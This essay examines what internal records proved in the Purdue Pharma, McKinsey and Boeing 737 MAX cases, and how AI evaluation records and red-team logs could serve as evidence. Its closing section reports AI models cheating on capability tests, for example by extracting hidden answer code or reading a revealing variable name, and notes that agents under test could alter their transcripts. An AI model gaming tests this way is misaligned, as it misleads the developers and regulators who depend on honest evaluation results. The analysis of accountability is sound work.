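In another example, Purdue claimed in draft launch materials that OxyContin produced "fewer peaks and valleys" in the blood than fast-acting oxycodone. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) questioned how the company had presented this claim, and in January 1996 Purdue told the agency that it had deleted it. In December 1998, a pharmacist working for Purdue taught much the same claim to all the company's district sales managers, using a graph that did not show the real trial data. Purdue's letters to the FDA make it hard to explain the later training as an innocent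 mistake.

The plea papers also show how a company's knowledge about one publication can accumulate. In March 2000 a medical journal published an article, partly drafted by Purdue employees, about arthritis patients on low doses of OxyContin. It reported no withdrawal syndrome during planned breaks from the drug and suggested that patients taking less than 60 mg a day could stop abruptly. A year earlier, a British affiliate had sent Purdue a list of eight patients in the study with possible withdrawal symptoms. The affiliate cautioned that some of these symptoms might be the pain coming back, so an honest scientist could perhaps have defended the article at that stage.

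By February 2001 that was much harder. A new review listed eleven patients whose records suggested withdrawal. An employee asked whether to write up the data or whether doing so would "add to the current negative press". A supervisor replied, "I would not write it up at this point." Between the review and the end of June, Purdue sent some of its sales representatives 10,615 copies of the article.

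Purdue had a partial defence in its label. The FDA had approved a sentence stating that the tablet's delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug", and the company told its representatives to use it. But Purdue had no clinical studies showing that OxyContin was less addictive or less open to abuse, and an FDA reviewer had written, "I would not allow a 'better' claim." Some representatives also told doctors that the sentence meant OxyContin caused no "buzz" and could "weed out" addicts, claims the FDA's approval did not cover. If outside testers approved one passage of an AI developer's system card, their approval would likewise do little to defend a broader claim in the company's advertising.

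Three executives pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour as "responsible corporate officers". A person can be convicted of this offence for having had the authority to prevent or correct a violation, even if they did not know about it. The executives did not agree that they had personally known all the facts the company admitted. In his *Opinion and Order* of July 2007, Chief Judge James Jones called the question of prison "a close one", but he did not imprison the executives because the government had not proved that they knew of the wrongdoing. The company agreed to pay $600 million, of which only $500,000 was a criminal fine, and the executives agreed to pay $34.5 million.

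### The 2020 guilty plea

Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to three felonies in November 2020. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty to Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*, it admitted telling the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) that it had an effective programme against diversion while it kept marketing opioids to more than 100 health care providers whom it had good reason to believe were diverting them. It also counted prescriptions from suspect doctors in the data it gave the DEA to justify larger manufacturing quotas. The other two felonies were conspiracies to pay kickbacks, one to doctors and the other to an electronic health records company.

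The admission announced in 2020 covered "more than 100" suspect providers, but the department's 2026 announcement of the sentence, *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*, refers to "hundreds of prescribers".

Some of the best-known details were not part of the plea. For example, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Global Resolution of Criminal and Civil Investigations* describes civil claims that Purdue learned patients called a doctor "the Candyman", and that its representatives still met the doctor more than 300 times. It states that the civil claims are allegations only. Members of the Sackler family paid $225 million to settle civil claims against them and denied wrongdoing. The deal did not protect any individual from prosecution.

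At the plea hearing, a prosecutor asked whether Purdue had knowingly and intentionally conspired to defraud the DEA. Good Morning America reports that Steve Miller, the company's chairman, answered "Yes". Miller joined in 2018, after the period covered by the admission, so his answer established the company's guilt but didn't show who at Purdue had known what.

### Sales notes and board reports in Massachusetts

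The Massachusetts Attorney General tried to show what particular people knew. The state's amended complaint, made public in January 2019, named Purdue and 17 current and former directors and officers, including eight members of the Sackler family. Purdue said the suit "distorts critical facts", Insurance Journal (2019) reported. The company filed for bankruptcy that September and the case never reached trial, so the claims described below remain allegations.

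The complaint begins with notes that Purdue sales representatives wrote after visiting doctors. It alleges that they visited Dr Fathalla Mashali, who ran pain clinics in Massachusetts and Rhode Island, more than 150 times between 2009 and 2013. In January 2012 a representative filed a "Report of Concern", the company's internal form for suspected abuse, after hearing that the DEA was investigating the Rhode Island office. She soon filed another, stating that insurers had dropped Mashali and patients had to pay $300 in cash.

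Purdue did not tell its representatives to stop promoting opioids to Mashali until July 2013. By then, one of them had described patients "literally lined out the door", and another had written that patients were bringing folding chairs. A sales manager noted that Mashali was the district's largest prescriber of OxyContin. Mashali later received an eight-year prison sentence for health care fraud.

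Those notes are good evidence of what the representatives and their managers knew. The complaint uses quarterly board reports to connect the directors to the problem. These reports gave the number of Reports of Concern and the number of field inquiries staff made in response.

| Quarter | Reports of Concern | Field inquiries |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2007 | 572 | 21 |
| July to September 2007 | 284 | 46 |
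| October to December 2007 | 689 | 21 |
| January to March 2008 | 853 | 17 |

That is 105 inquiries for 2,398 reports, or about one for every 23. Several reports may have concerned the same doctor, and some were probably groundless. A director could not have learned anything about Mashali from the totals. But a Massachusetts court judgment of May 2007 had required Purdue to conduct an inquiry whenever it identified potential abuse or diversion. A director who read these figures every three months would have had good reason to ask whether the company was complying. If, as the complaint also alleges, the Sacklers requested detailed reports about suspect doctors, including how much money Purdue made from them, they knew much more than the totals.

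In February 2001, after a federal prosecutor reported 59 deaths from OxyContin in one state, Richard Sackler, then Purdue's chief executive, wrote in an internal email that it "could have been far worse". The email is callous and shows that he knew people were dying, but it does not show that he knew any marketing claim was false. A 1997 email from Robert Kaiko, whom the complaint calls OxyContin's inventor, is better evidence of that. Kaiko warned Sackler against selling the drug without strict controls in some countries, and wrote that Purdue did not have a strong enough case to argue that OxyContin had "minimal or no abuse liability".

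The complaint also treats some messages as attempts to avoid leaving evidence. When a representative put her sales pitch to a doctor in an email, the vice president of sales wrote, "Fire her now!" In 2008 Mortimer Sackler asked why Purdue was not studying whether its planned crush-resistant tablets would be safer, and Richard Sackler replied, "give me a call at home". The attorney general infers that Richard wanted no written record. That may be true, but relatives who run a business together also phone each other for ordinary reasons. Mortimer's question is more useful to an investigator because it shows that a director had identified a safety study the company could run.

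Investigators can also use emails to counter a later denial. John Stewart, another former chief executive, filed a sworn declaration to distance himself from sales activity in Massachusetts. The state responded with emails in which he gave instructions about the sales campaign, including one from 2011 asking the vice president of sales for an action plan.

### Suspicious orders and the federal shipment database

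Purdue made the pills, but wholesale distributors delivered most opioids to pharmacies. A DEA regulation from the 1970s requires distributors to run a system to detect suspicious orders and to report them to the agency. Suspicious orders include those that are unusually large, unusually frequent or far from a customer's normal pattern.

A distributor's own system can therefore produce evidence against it. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit upheld the DEA's decision to revoke the registration of the distributor Masters Pharmaceutical. The DEA did not need an email admitting that orders looked wrong, because the company's software had held up unusual orders and staff had filled many of them without reporting or properly investigating them.

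Manufacturers and distributors must also report their sales of certain controlled drugs to a DEA database called ARCOS (Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System). Each record identifies the seller, the buyer, the drug, the quantity and the date. Analysts can trace shipments to a particular pharmacy, but not to the patients who took the pills.

About 1,300 plaintiffs, mostly local governments, were suing opioid companies in a group of cases before Judge Dan Polster in Ohio. Polster ordered the DEA to give the plaintiffs its ARCOS shipment data for 2006 to 2014. Quimbee's *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* explains that he rejected the DEA's arguments that disclosure would hamper law enforcement and harm the companies' competitive position. But the parties agreed to an order keeping the data from the press.

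The Washington Post and HD Media, a West Virginia newspaper publisher, asked the counties for the data under state public-records laws, but Polster refused to allow its release. Courthouse News quotes his view that "discovery is a private process" meant to help the parties prepare for trial and, in this case, negotiate a settlement. In June 2019 a divided Sixth Circuit panel overturned the secrecy order. Judge Eric Clay (2019), in *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation*, also threw out the orders that had let the parties file sealed or redacted court papers. Polster then released the data through 2012, although two distributors asked the appeals court to stop him.

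The data, which the Post published that July, showed that companies had distributed about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills from 2006 to 2012, or roughly 36 a year for every person in the United States. Local figures were better evidence of what the companies knew. The Charleston Gazette-Mail, later an HD Media newspaper, had already used DEA data to report that distributors sent almost nine million hydrocodone pills in two years to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of 392 people. That was about 31 pills per resident per day. Some customers undoubtedly came from elsewhere, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole number.

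A plaintiff can use such data to prove knowledge. The distributor knew how much it had shipped, because it had filled the orders and reported the sales, and the regulation specified which patterns to look for. If shipments to a pharmacy rose sharply and the distributor reported nothing suspicious, either its staff noticed and kept quiet or the company was not running the system the law required. The data alone cannot show which happened. Keeping quiet would suggest actual knowledge, whereas a broken system might be mere negligence, unless managers knew it was broken and left it that way. Even so, the plaintiff has a strong case before reading any emails. If the law required AI developers to log certain test results, an investigator could make a similar argument from a log showing repeated break-ins and a company report that mentioned none.

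Distributors argued that they had shipped legal drugs to licensed pharmacies to fill prescriptions from licensed doctors. They also pointed out that the DEA had the ARCOS data and set the national production quotas. A distributor could see only its own sales, and until Congress changed the law in 2018, the DEA did not have to tell it how much others were sending to the same pharmacy. This is a good answer to the claim that a company should have known the total number of pills reaching a town, but a poor one to the claim that it failed to report its own unusual orders. Purdue's argument was even weaker because it had admitted misleading the DEA about diversion and quotas.

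Still, regulators did fail. At Purdue's sentencing in April 2026, Judge Madeline Cox Arleo told victims, "Your government failed you," according to Fox Business' *Purdue Pharma sentenced to $5.5B in opioid criminal case* (2026).

### Cases that Purdue won

Before the 2007 plea, Purdue repeatedly defeated lawsuits by people who said OxyContin had injured them. In *McCauley v. Purdue Pharma* (2004), a federal court in Virginia ruled for the company without a trial. The court said the plaintiffs lacked evidence that OxyContin had caused their injuries, and that showing the injuries had followed their use of the drug was not enough. In a Texas case two years later, the prescribing doctor testified that a stronger warning would not have changed the decision to prescribe OxyContin.

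Jones listed these cases in 2007 to explain why he would not order Purdue to compensate individual victims as part of the sentence. Purdue had argued that an insurer seeking compensation would have to identify a false statement by a particular representative to a particular doctor, and show that the doctor prescribed OxyContin because of it. The insurer would also have to prove that it had paid more than it would have for an alternative. Jones agreed that such disputes could take months or years.

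Purdue Pharma (2019) made the argument again, saying that Massachusetts "fails to show such causation" between the alleged conduct and the opioid crisis. Neither the earlier rulings nor this reply established that Purdue had been honest about the drug. Similarly, someone who proved that an AI developer had concealed a dangerous capability might still lose a claim for damages, for instance if the attacker who harmed them could have caused the same harm with another company's model.

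### McKinsey and the deleted files

The consulting firm McKinsey advised Purdue on how to sell more OxyContin, including in a 2013 project. In December 2024 it agreed to pay $650 million to resolve federal criminal and civil investigations into that work. The firm had already reached settlements worth $989.9 million over its work for Purdue, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2024). Prosecutors charged McKinsey's US subsidiary with conspiring to misbrand a drug and with destroying records, but agreed to defer prosecution for five years on certain conditions.

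Prosecutors also charged Martin Elling, a former McKinsey senior partner who had worked for Purdue, with one count of knowingly destroying records with intent to obstruct a federal investigation, according to the Justice Department's announcement on the FDA website. He pleaded guilty in January 2025. *McKinsey: Deferred Prosecution and Corporate Accountability*, by the law firm Dynamis LLP, reports that after states sued people at Purdue, Elling emailed colleagues suggesting that they delete Purdue documents. A forensic examination later found that he had removed Purdue files from his work laptop.

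The deletion was much easier to prosecute than the advice. Advising a company to send its sales staff to its biggest customers is normally legal. To convict a consultant of conspiracy, prosecutors would have to prove from slides and emails written by many people that the consultant knew the plan would involve illegal sales and agreed to help with it. Most of those documents would also have an innocent explanation. Legal Newsline reports that this was the first time a consulting firm had been held criminally accountable for advice that led to a client's crimes, so prosecutors had no similar case to follow.

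For the obstruction charge, prosecutors had to prove only that Elling destroyed records and meant to impede an investigation. The law can apply even if the missing files contained no evidence of a crime and the investigation had not yet begun. The laptop showed that Elling had deleted records, and his own email helped to show his intent. An AI engineer who deleted transcripts of alarming test runs to keep them from investigators could face the same charge, even if the company's system card turned out to be accurate.

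Elling's guilty plea shows that he wanted to keep the files from investigators, but not that he thought the advice was illegal when he gave it. McKinsey (2024) apologised for its work for Purdue and for "the actions of a former partner who deleted documents". It also said it should have appreciated the harm opioids were causing.

Records can also be destroyed legally. WJCT's *Massachusetts Attorney General Implicates Family Behind Purdue Pharma In Opioid Deaths* reports that about four years earlier, Kentucky's attorney general had agreed to Purdue's demand that the prosecutor destroy millions of pages of documents. A government that accepts such a term may get its money sooner, but it makes later investigations harder.

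### The settlement and the document archive

In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected Purdue's earlier bankruptcy plan because it would have shielded the Sacklers from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to give up their claims. A bankruptcy judge approved a new plan in November 2025. It will pay creditors at least $7.4 billion, including more than $6.5 billion from settlements with Sackler family members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Bankruptcy Plan, Sackler Settlement Clear Legal Hurdles* (2025).

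On 28 April 2026 Arleo ordered Purdue to pay the penalties it had agreed to in 2020, a fine of $3.544 billion and a forfeiture of $2 billion. The government will collect much less, because the fine is one of many claims against a bankrupt company and prosecutors will credit up to $1.775 billion against the forfeiture for money that goes to state, local and tribal governments.

The plan took effect on 1 May, according to *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*, an announcement by Purdue's lawyers, Davis Polk. A new public-benefit company, Knoa Pharma, took over the drug business. Appeals against the plan were still pending that month, according to *Purdue Pharma*, by the bankruptcy blog ElevenFlo.

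The settlement includes $865 million for individual victims. KTVU's *$5.5B judgment against Purdue Pharma paves way for opioid deal* reports that many may get nothing because they cannot find the old prescription records they need to qualify.

Purdue's sentence also requires a public repository of documents relating to the criminal charges. The wider settlement should release far more documents, over 30 million about Purdue and the Sacklers' opioid business, according to the state attorneys general who announced it in January 2025. The University of California, San Francisco, which also keeps the tobacco papers, has run a public archive of opioid industry documents with Johns Hopkins University since 2021.

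## Boeing 737 MAX: what employees knew and what the regulator was told

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in less than five months. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On both flights, flight-control software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor was giving false readings.

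This case resembles AI more closely than the tobacco and opioid cases do, because Boeing changed MCAS during development. A description of the system that was accurate in 2015 was badly wrong a year later. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also relied on Boeing for most of what it knew.

Much of the evidence comes from two documents. One is the 2021 deferred prosecution agreement between Boeing and the U.S. Department of Justice, in which the company admitted a list of facts. The other is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Still, the report's account of MCAS rests largely on Boeing's own emails.

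### How MCAS worked and how it grew

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This made the nose tend to rise during a sharp, high-speed turn that airline pilots would not normally fly but that the FAA required as a test. Boeing added MCAS to correct the problem. It worked like this:

1. A sensor on the side of the plane measured the angle of attack, which is roughly the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.
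2. If the angle was too high, the flight computer moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.
3. The nose went down.
4. If the sensor still showed a high angle after the pilots had brought the nose back up, the software could push it down again.

The original version of MCAS activated only above about Mach 0.6 and under a strong G-force, and it could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the plane handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees and activate from about Mach 0.2, a speed typical of takeoff and landing.

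A plane can stall at low speed without much G-force, so Boeing stopped requiring high G-force for MCAS to activate. MCAS then depended on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, though every MAX had two.

### What the FAA's training group heard

One part of the FAA decided whether the plane was airworthy, and another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots of the older 737 would need. According to the deferred prosecution agreement, Boeing told the airworthiness staff that MCAS had a wider range but did not tell the Aircraft Evaluation Group.

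Boeing wanted the group to require no more than "Level B" training, which a pilot could finish on a tablet in a few hours. A tougher ruling could have required every pilot to train in a flight simulator. Under its contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing would then have owed a discount of at least $1 million on each plane. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing risked losing between $200 million and nearly $400 million on that contract alone.

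Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, led the team that gave the training group its information. He is "Boeing Employee-1" in the agreement.

| Date | What people at Boeing knew or did | What the training group knew |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator | Nothing about the test |
| June 2013 | Employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system | Nothing about the plan |
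| June 2015 | Forkner and others briefed the group | MCAS worked only in the high-speed turn, which was then true |
| 30 March 2016 | Leverkuhn and Teal approved the redesign. About three hours later, Forkner asked to remove MCAS from the crew manual | It agreed, unaware of the redesign |
| 16 August 2016 | Forkner told colleagues that the programme's managers were "VERY happy" with the group's provisional Level B decision | It still believed the 2015 description |
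| 15 November 2016 | Forkner and a second technical pilot realised that MCAS worked at low speed | Neither of them told it |
| 22 November 2016 and 17 January 2017 | Forkner asked the group to delete MCAS from its report | He said MCAS was outside the normal operating range |
| 5 July 2017 | The two pilots knew the group's picture was wrong | It published its report, with Level B training and no mention of MCAS |
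| After 29 October 2018 | The second pilot told an FAA employee that he had not known about the wider range | It learned of the wider range for the first time |

The House Transportation Committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign when he sent his request, so the two events of 30 March 2016 may not have been a coordinated plan, even though they look like one. His messages from November suggest that he didn't know, because he reacted to the change with surprise. The Justice Department also dated the conspiracy from November.

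The 2013 plan is better evidence of motive. The meeting's minutes include a warning that if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". The employees at the meeting, none of whom was a senior executive, decided to present MCAS to outsiders as part of the speed trim system, which already adjusted the stabiliser automatically. This description was technically accurate, and Boeing later pointed out that the team had kept the name MCAS and that its staff had described the system to the FAA as "new".

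Boeing wrote to the committee in September 2020 that it "did not hide MCAS from the FAA". It said it had told regulators about MCAS's wider range many times, and that FAA staff had watched the redesigned system on test flights. The prosecution agreement partly supports this. But Forkner's team was responsible for informing the training group, and telling a different office about the change did not correct what that group believed. An AI developer would have the same weakness in its defence if it reported a dangerous test result to one agency while letting another rely on an old system card.

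### The slow pilot and the engineers' questions

The test pilot who took more than 10 seconds to respond found the result "catastrophic", because by then it was impossible to keep the plane from going too fast. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. It told the committee that it had found no record of sharing any of them with the FAA and that it had no obligation to share them.

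The test doesn't prove that Boeing thought MCAS was unsafe. The same document put the typical reaction time at about four seconds, so engineers could have regarded the slow response as an outlier. The test also predated the 2016 redesign, and Boeing kept citing it after giving MCAS much more power. In December 2018, Boeing acknowledged to the FAA that it had not redone its analysis of possible failures after the redesign. A developer that copied an old evaluation result into the system card for a more capable model would make a similar mistake.

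Teal told committee staff that when he approved the redesign, he did not know about the slow response, the reliance on one sensor or the possibility of repeated activation. He said he had relied on the engineers. If he did not know those facts, he could not have been concealing them, but it is alarming that he could approve the change without learning them.

Some engineers saw the problems. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" (AOA means angle of attack). In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against him, an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. The answer was that it probably wasn't, except that the pilot "could fight the MCAS input and over time" end up with the stabiliser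 badly out of position, which is close to what happened in both crashes.

Participants in a meeting on 22 June 2016 concluded that no redesign was needed. Boeing later told the committee that its experts had believed crews could manage the condition with well-understood techniques. These emails would support a negligence case against Boeing but weaken a fraud charge, because they show people discussing the danger and reaching the wrong conclusion.

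In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the MAX factory, emailed the head of the 737 programme about exhausted production workers and quality problems, and wrote that "all my internal warning bells are going off". When they met five weeks later, Pierson said the military would stop work under such conditions. He testified that the manager replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing has denied that the production problems he described were linked to the crashes. His warning shows that management heard about safety concerns, but it is not evidence that anyone knew about the fault in MCAS.

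The evidence of concealment is stronger for a cockpit alert that was supposed to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing complained to its supplier that the alert did not work on most MAX planes. It planned to fix the software in 2020, and drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. A year after the complaint, it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked. Boeing blamed the supplier's software, and the FAA said its safety rules did not require the alert, although Boeing had to install a working one once it was part of the approved design. Boeing might therefore have argued that the manual's false statement was unimportant, but its 2017 complaint would have made it hard to argue that it didn't know the statement was false.

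### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

Several of the Boeing employees who knew these things also represented the regulator. The FAA allows company employees, called "authorised representatives", to check on its behalf that a design follows the rules. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. At least four of these representatives knew about the slow test pilot, and the House Transportation Committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. One had agreed to the 2013 plan for describing MCAS, and another to delaying the repair of the sensor alert.

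In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. An AI developer's staff would face similar pressures if they ran safety tests on a government's behalf, and so might an outside investigator paid by the developer to examine an incident.

Some of Boeing's failures to inform the FAA broke no rule. After the Lion Air crash, the agency's draft review found gaps in what Boeing had told it about MCAS but no "noncompliances". The committee concluded from this that the rules were inadequate, and argued that companies should have to disclose results like the 2012 test. The same finding made that test a poor basis for a criminal charge, although it was the most alarming one in Boeing's files, and Forkner's statements to the training group were more promising for a prosecutor.

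### Forkner's messages and his acquittal

On 15 November 2016 Forkner was flying a simulator when MCAS seemed to activate at low speed. He sent the second technical pilot a "shocker alert" that MCAS was "running rampant in the sim on me", then wrote, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His colleague answered that it wasn't a lie, because "no one told us that was the case".

The exchange suggests that Forkner had been honest until then, but it also makes his later emails look much worse. A week after the exchange, he proposed removing MCAS from the training group's draft report, saying it was "outside normal operating envelope", and in January he wrote that it was "way outside". According to the agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, a senior engineer had by then confirmed to him that MCAS could activate in conditions other than the high-speed turn.

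Boeing gave the messages to prosecutors in early 2019 but did not give them to the FAA until October, and the agency's head demanded an explanation.

A grand jury indicted Forkner in October 2021 on two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts and four of wire fraud. Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the aircraft-parts counts before trial. Forkner's lawyers argued that the messages described a malfunctioning simulator, that Boeing's engineers had never properly told him about the redesign, and that he was a scapegoat. On 23 March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth acquitted him of the remaining counts after deliberating for less than two hours.

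Yet Boeing had already admitted that it conspired to defraud the FAA through Forkner and the second pilot. The two outcomes can be reconciled, partly because the charges were different. Boeing admitted interfering with the training group's work. In the wire-fraud counts, prosecutors accused Forkner of scheming to get money from Boeing's airline customers by deceiving them. A juror could have believed that he misled the FAA and still doubted that he meant to cheat an airline.

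Nobody tested Boeing's admission at trial. The company agreed that the facts it admitted proved the charge beyond a reasonable doubt, but it did so in a deal that spared it a conviction. It also agreed that MCAS was an aircraft "part" under federal law, a claim Judge O'Connor rejected when Forkner challenged it. Boeing had a reason to accept a version of events in which two pilots deceived the FAA and senior management did not facilitate the misconduct. Forkner had a strong reason to fight the charges because he faced prison. Boeing's admissions did not bind him, and his lawyers could offer an innocent reading of each message.

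The jury did not have to explain its verdict, and it may have acquitted Forkner without believing that he had told the FAA the truth. But the messages did not lead to a conviction, even though they were about as explicit as an investigator could hope for. Prosecutors never charged the second pilot. According to the agreement, he told an FAA employee after the Lion Air crash that he had not known about the wider range, although he had discussed it with Forkner two years earlier. That denial may be better evidence of a guilty mind than anything in the chat, because it is hard to explain as confusion about a simulator.

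Forkner's team spoke for Boeing about a system that other employees had redesigned, and he seems to have learned of the change by accident. Courts are wary of convicting a company by adding together what different employees knew, so prosecutors needed someone who both knew the truth and made the misleading statements. They found two such people but tried only one, and failed to convict him. An investigator of an AI developer could face the same difficulty if the people who dealt with regulators were not the people who built or tested the model.

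### The case against the company

The 2021 agreement required Boeing to pay about $2.5 billion. Of that, $243.6 million was a criminal penalty, equal to the amount Boeing estimated it had saved by avoiding simulator training. The rest was to compensate airlines ($1.77 billion) and the families of people killed in the crashes ($500 million). Prosecutors agreed to drop the conspiracy charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms. The families had no say in the agreement. In October 2022 O'Connor ruled that the people killed were crime victims under federal law because they would not have died without Boeing's conspiracy.

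On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year agreement ended, a panel blew off a MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. Fortune (2024) reports that nobody was seriously hurt, but the Justice Department opened a new investigation. On 14 May, the department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Boeing Company* explains that the company had failed to design, implement and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud. This finding concerned weak controls and did not establish a second deception.

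Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty to the original conspiracy charge and spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety, according to Fortune's *Boeing pleads guilty to fraud in fatal 737 Max crashes* (2024). The court still had to accept the plea. Paul Cassell, a lawyer for many of the families, called the agreement a "sweetheart" deal. Naoise Connolly Ryan and other relatives filed a *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (2024), arguing that the 55 facts Boeing and the government had agreed on were too limited.

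O'Connor rejected the plea agreement in December 2024 because of its terms for an independent monitor, not because of the strength of the evidence. He objected to a provision on considering diversity when choosing the monitor and to how little say the court would have over the monitor.

In May 2025 the department decided not to prosecute. OPB (2025) reports that senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal had warned that letting Boeing avoid accountability "would be a serious mistake". The non-prosecution agreement required Boeing to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the families, and to hire a compliance consultant instead of having a monitor. O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November 2025, writing that he disagreed with the government about the public interest but lacked the authority to stop it. Neither Boeing nor any individual had been convicted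 of the conspiracy the company admitted in 2021.

### Investors and missing board records

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had an easier case. In September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, and its former chief executive Dennis Muilenburg $1 million, to settle charges that they had misled investors after the crashes. Neither admitted or denied the SEC's findings.

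One of the statements, a press release from November 2018, highlighted possible mistakes by Lion Air's pilots and mechanics and called the MAX "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The SEC found that Boeing had by then concluded internally that MCAS was a safety issue and had begun to redesign it. After the second crash, Muilenburg said publicly that nothing had slipped through the certification process, although the company had already found documents suggesting otherwise. The SEC relied on provisions that require only negligence, so it did not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive. It also needed to show only what Boeing knew when it made those statements, not what each engineer had known in 2016.

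Shareholders sued Boeing's directors in Delaware, where the company is incorporated. Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor a company's most important risks. Before filing, the shareholders used their right to inspect company records and obtained more than 630,000 pages. They found no board committee responsible for aircraft safety, no regular board discussion of it and no rule requiring managers to report safety problems to the board.

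In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed the main claim against the directors to proceed. The records did not show that the board had regularly discussed safety. She reasoned that they probably would have if it had, so she could infer that it had not. She also relied on public statements in which David Calhoun, then the lead director, described oversight that the records did not support. She assumed the shareholders' allegations were true, as judges do at that stage. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, without admitting wrongdoing.

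The ruling makes it risky for directors to avoid creating written records. If an AI developer's board minutes never mentioned tests for dangerous capabilities, a Delaware court could draw the same inference about its directors. That would support a claim that they had failed to supervise the company, but it would not show that they knew what its models could do.

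## What evaluation records and red-team logs can prove

Boeing recorded its test pilot's slow reaction in a few lines of an internal document. A test of an AI model can leave a much fuller record, because the software that runs the test can save every step. If the developer kept all of it, an investigator could learn which version of the model its staff tested, what tools they gave it, how it used them, and who saw the score before the launch.

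### The records that one test leaves

A test for a dangerous capability has about nine steps, and the record from each step helps prove a different part of the case.

| Step | Record | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the tasks | Task files, answer key, messages about why staff chose them | The company considered the capability important |
| Choose a checkpoint | Identifier and date of the saved copy | The capability existed in the model that the company described publicly |
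| Set the elicitation | Settings file with the tools, prompts, number of attempts and active safeguards | Whether a low score reflects the model or a weak test |
| Run the model | Transcript of each attempt | The model did the task without human help |
| Score the runs | Scores, marking rules, list of discarded runs | The capability existed, and nobody chose the marking rule to suit the result |
| Compare with the threshold | The version of the safety framework then in force | The result was important by the company's own standard |
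| Review the result | Memo, comments, list of recipients | Named people knew |
| Decide to launch | Dated approval, with any conditions | What the approver knew at the time |
| Publish the system card | Final text, earlier drafts, change log | The statement was false or incomplete, and who made it so |

An investigator needs the identifier of the checkpoint that was tested, because one model name can cover several versions. Anthropic gave the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) two checkpoints of its Mythos Preview model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer checkpoint was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated cyberattacks. A claim about what "Mythos Preview" could do might therefore have been true of only one checkpoint. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*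 (2025) notes that Anthropic ran its final safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released, which removes this doubt for those tests.

Transcripts can expose a faulty test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one in which models had to pick which proteins in each group of five would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Staff who analysed the transcripts found that some partly trained versions had inferred that the answer was always one, because a variable in the test software had a name containing "single_true". The scores alone could not have revealed this. Transcripts are usually the best evidence of what a model did, provided the AI agents under test could not alter them.

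A model's score can depend on how testers count attempts in which it cheated. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave an estimate of about 11 hours, discarding them gave 71, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. A company that wanted a low number could get one by choosing the marking rule, without altering the data, so an investigator should check whether staff chose the rule before or after they saw the results.

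Refusals can also move a score across a threshold. On a 60-question test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33%, below OpenAI's threshold of 80%. But the model had refused to answer many questions fully, and counting those refusals as correct answers raised the score to 90%. OpenAI published both scores. Publishing only the lower one would have been accurate but misleading.

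The same system card mentions three records that an investigator could request by name. OpenAI describes the card's section on safeguards as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which informed a recommendation by its Safety Advisory Group and then a decision by its leaders.

In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model do harmful things. They follow whatever looks promising, so a success in their logs proves that the model can do something but not how often it does. A failure proves less, because another tester might have succeeded. A tester who gets past a model's refusals has shown that the safeguards failed, but the capability is dangerous only if the model's answer would help an attacker.

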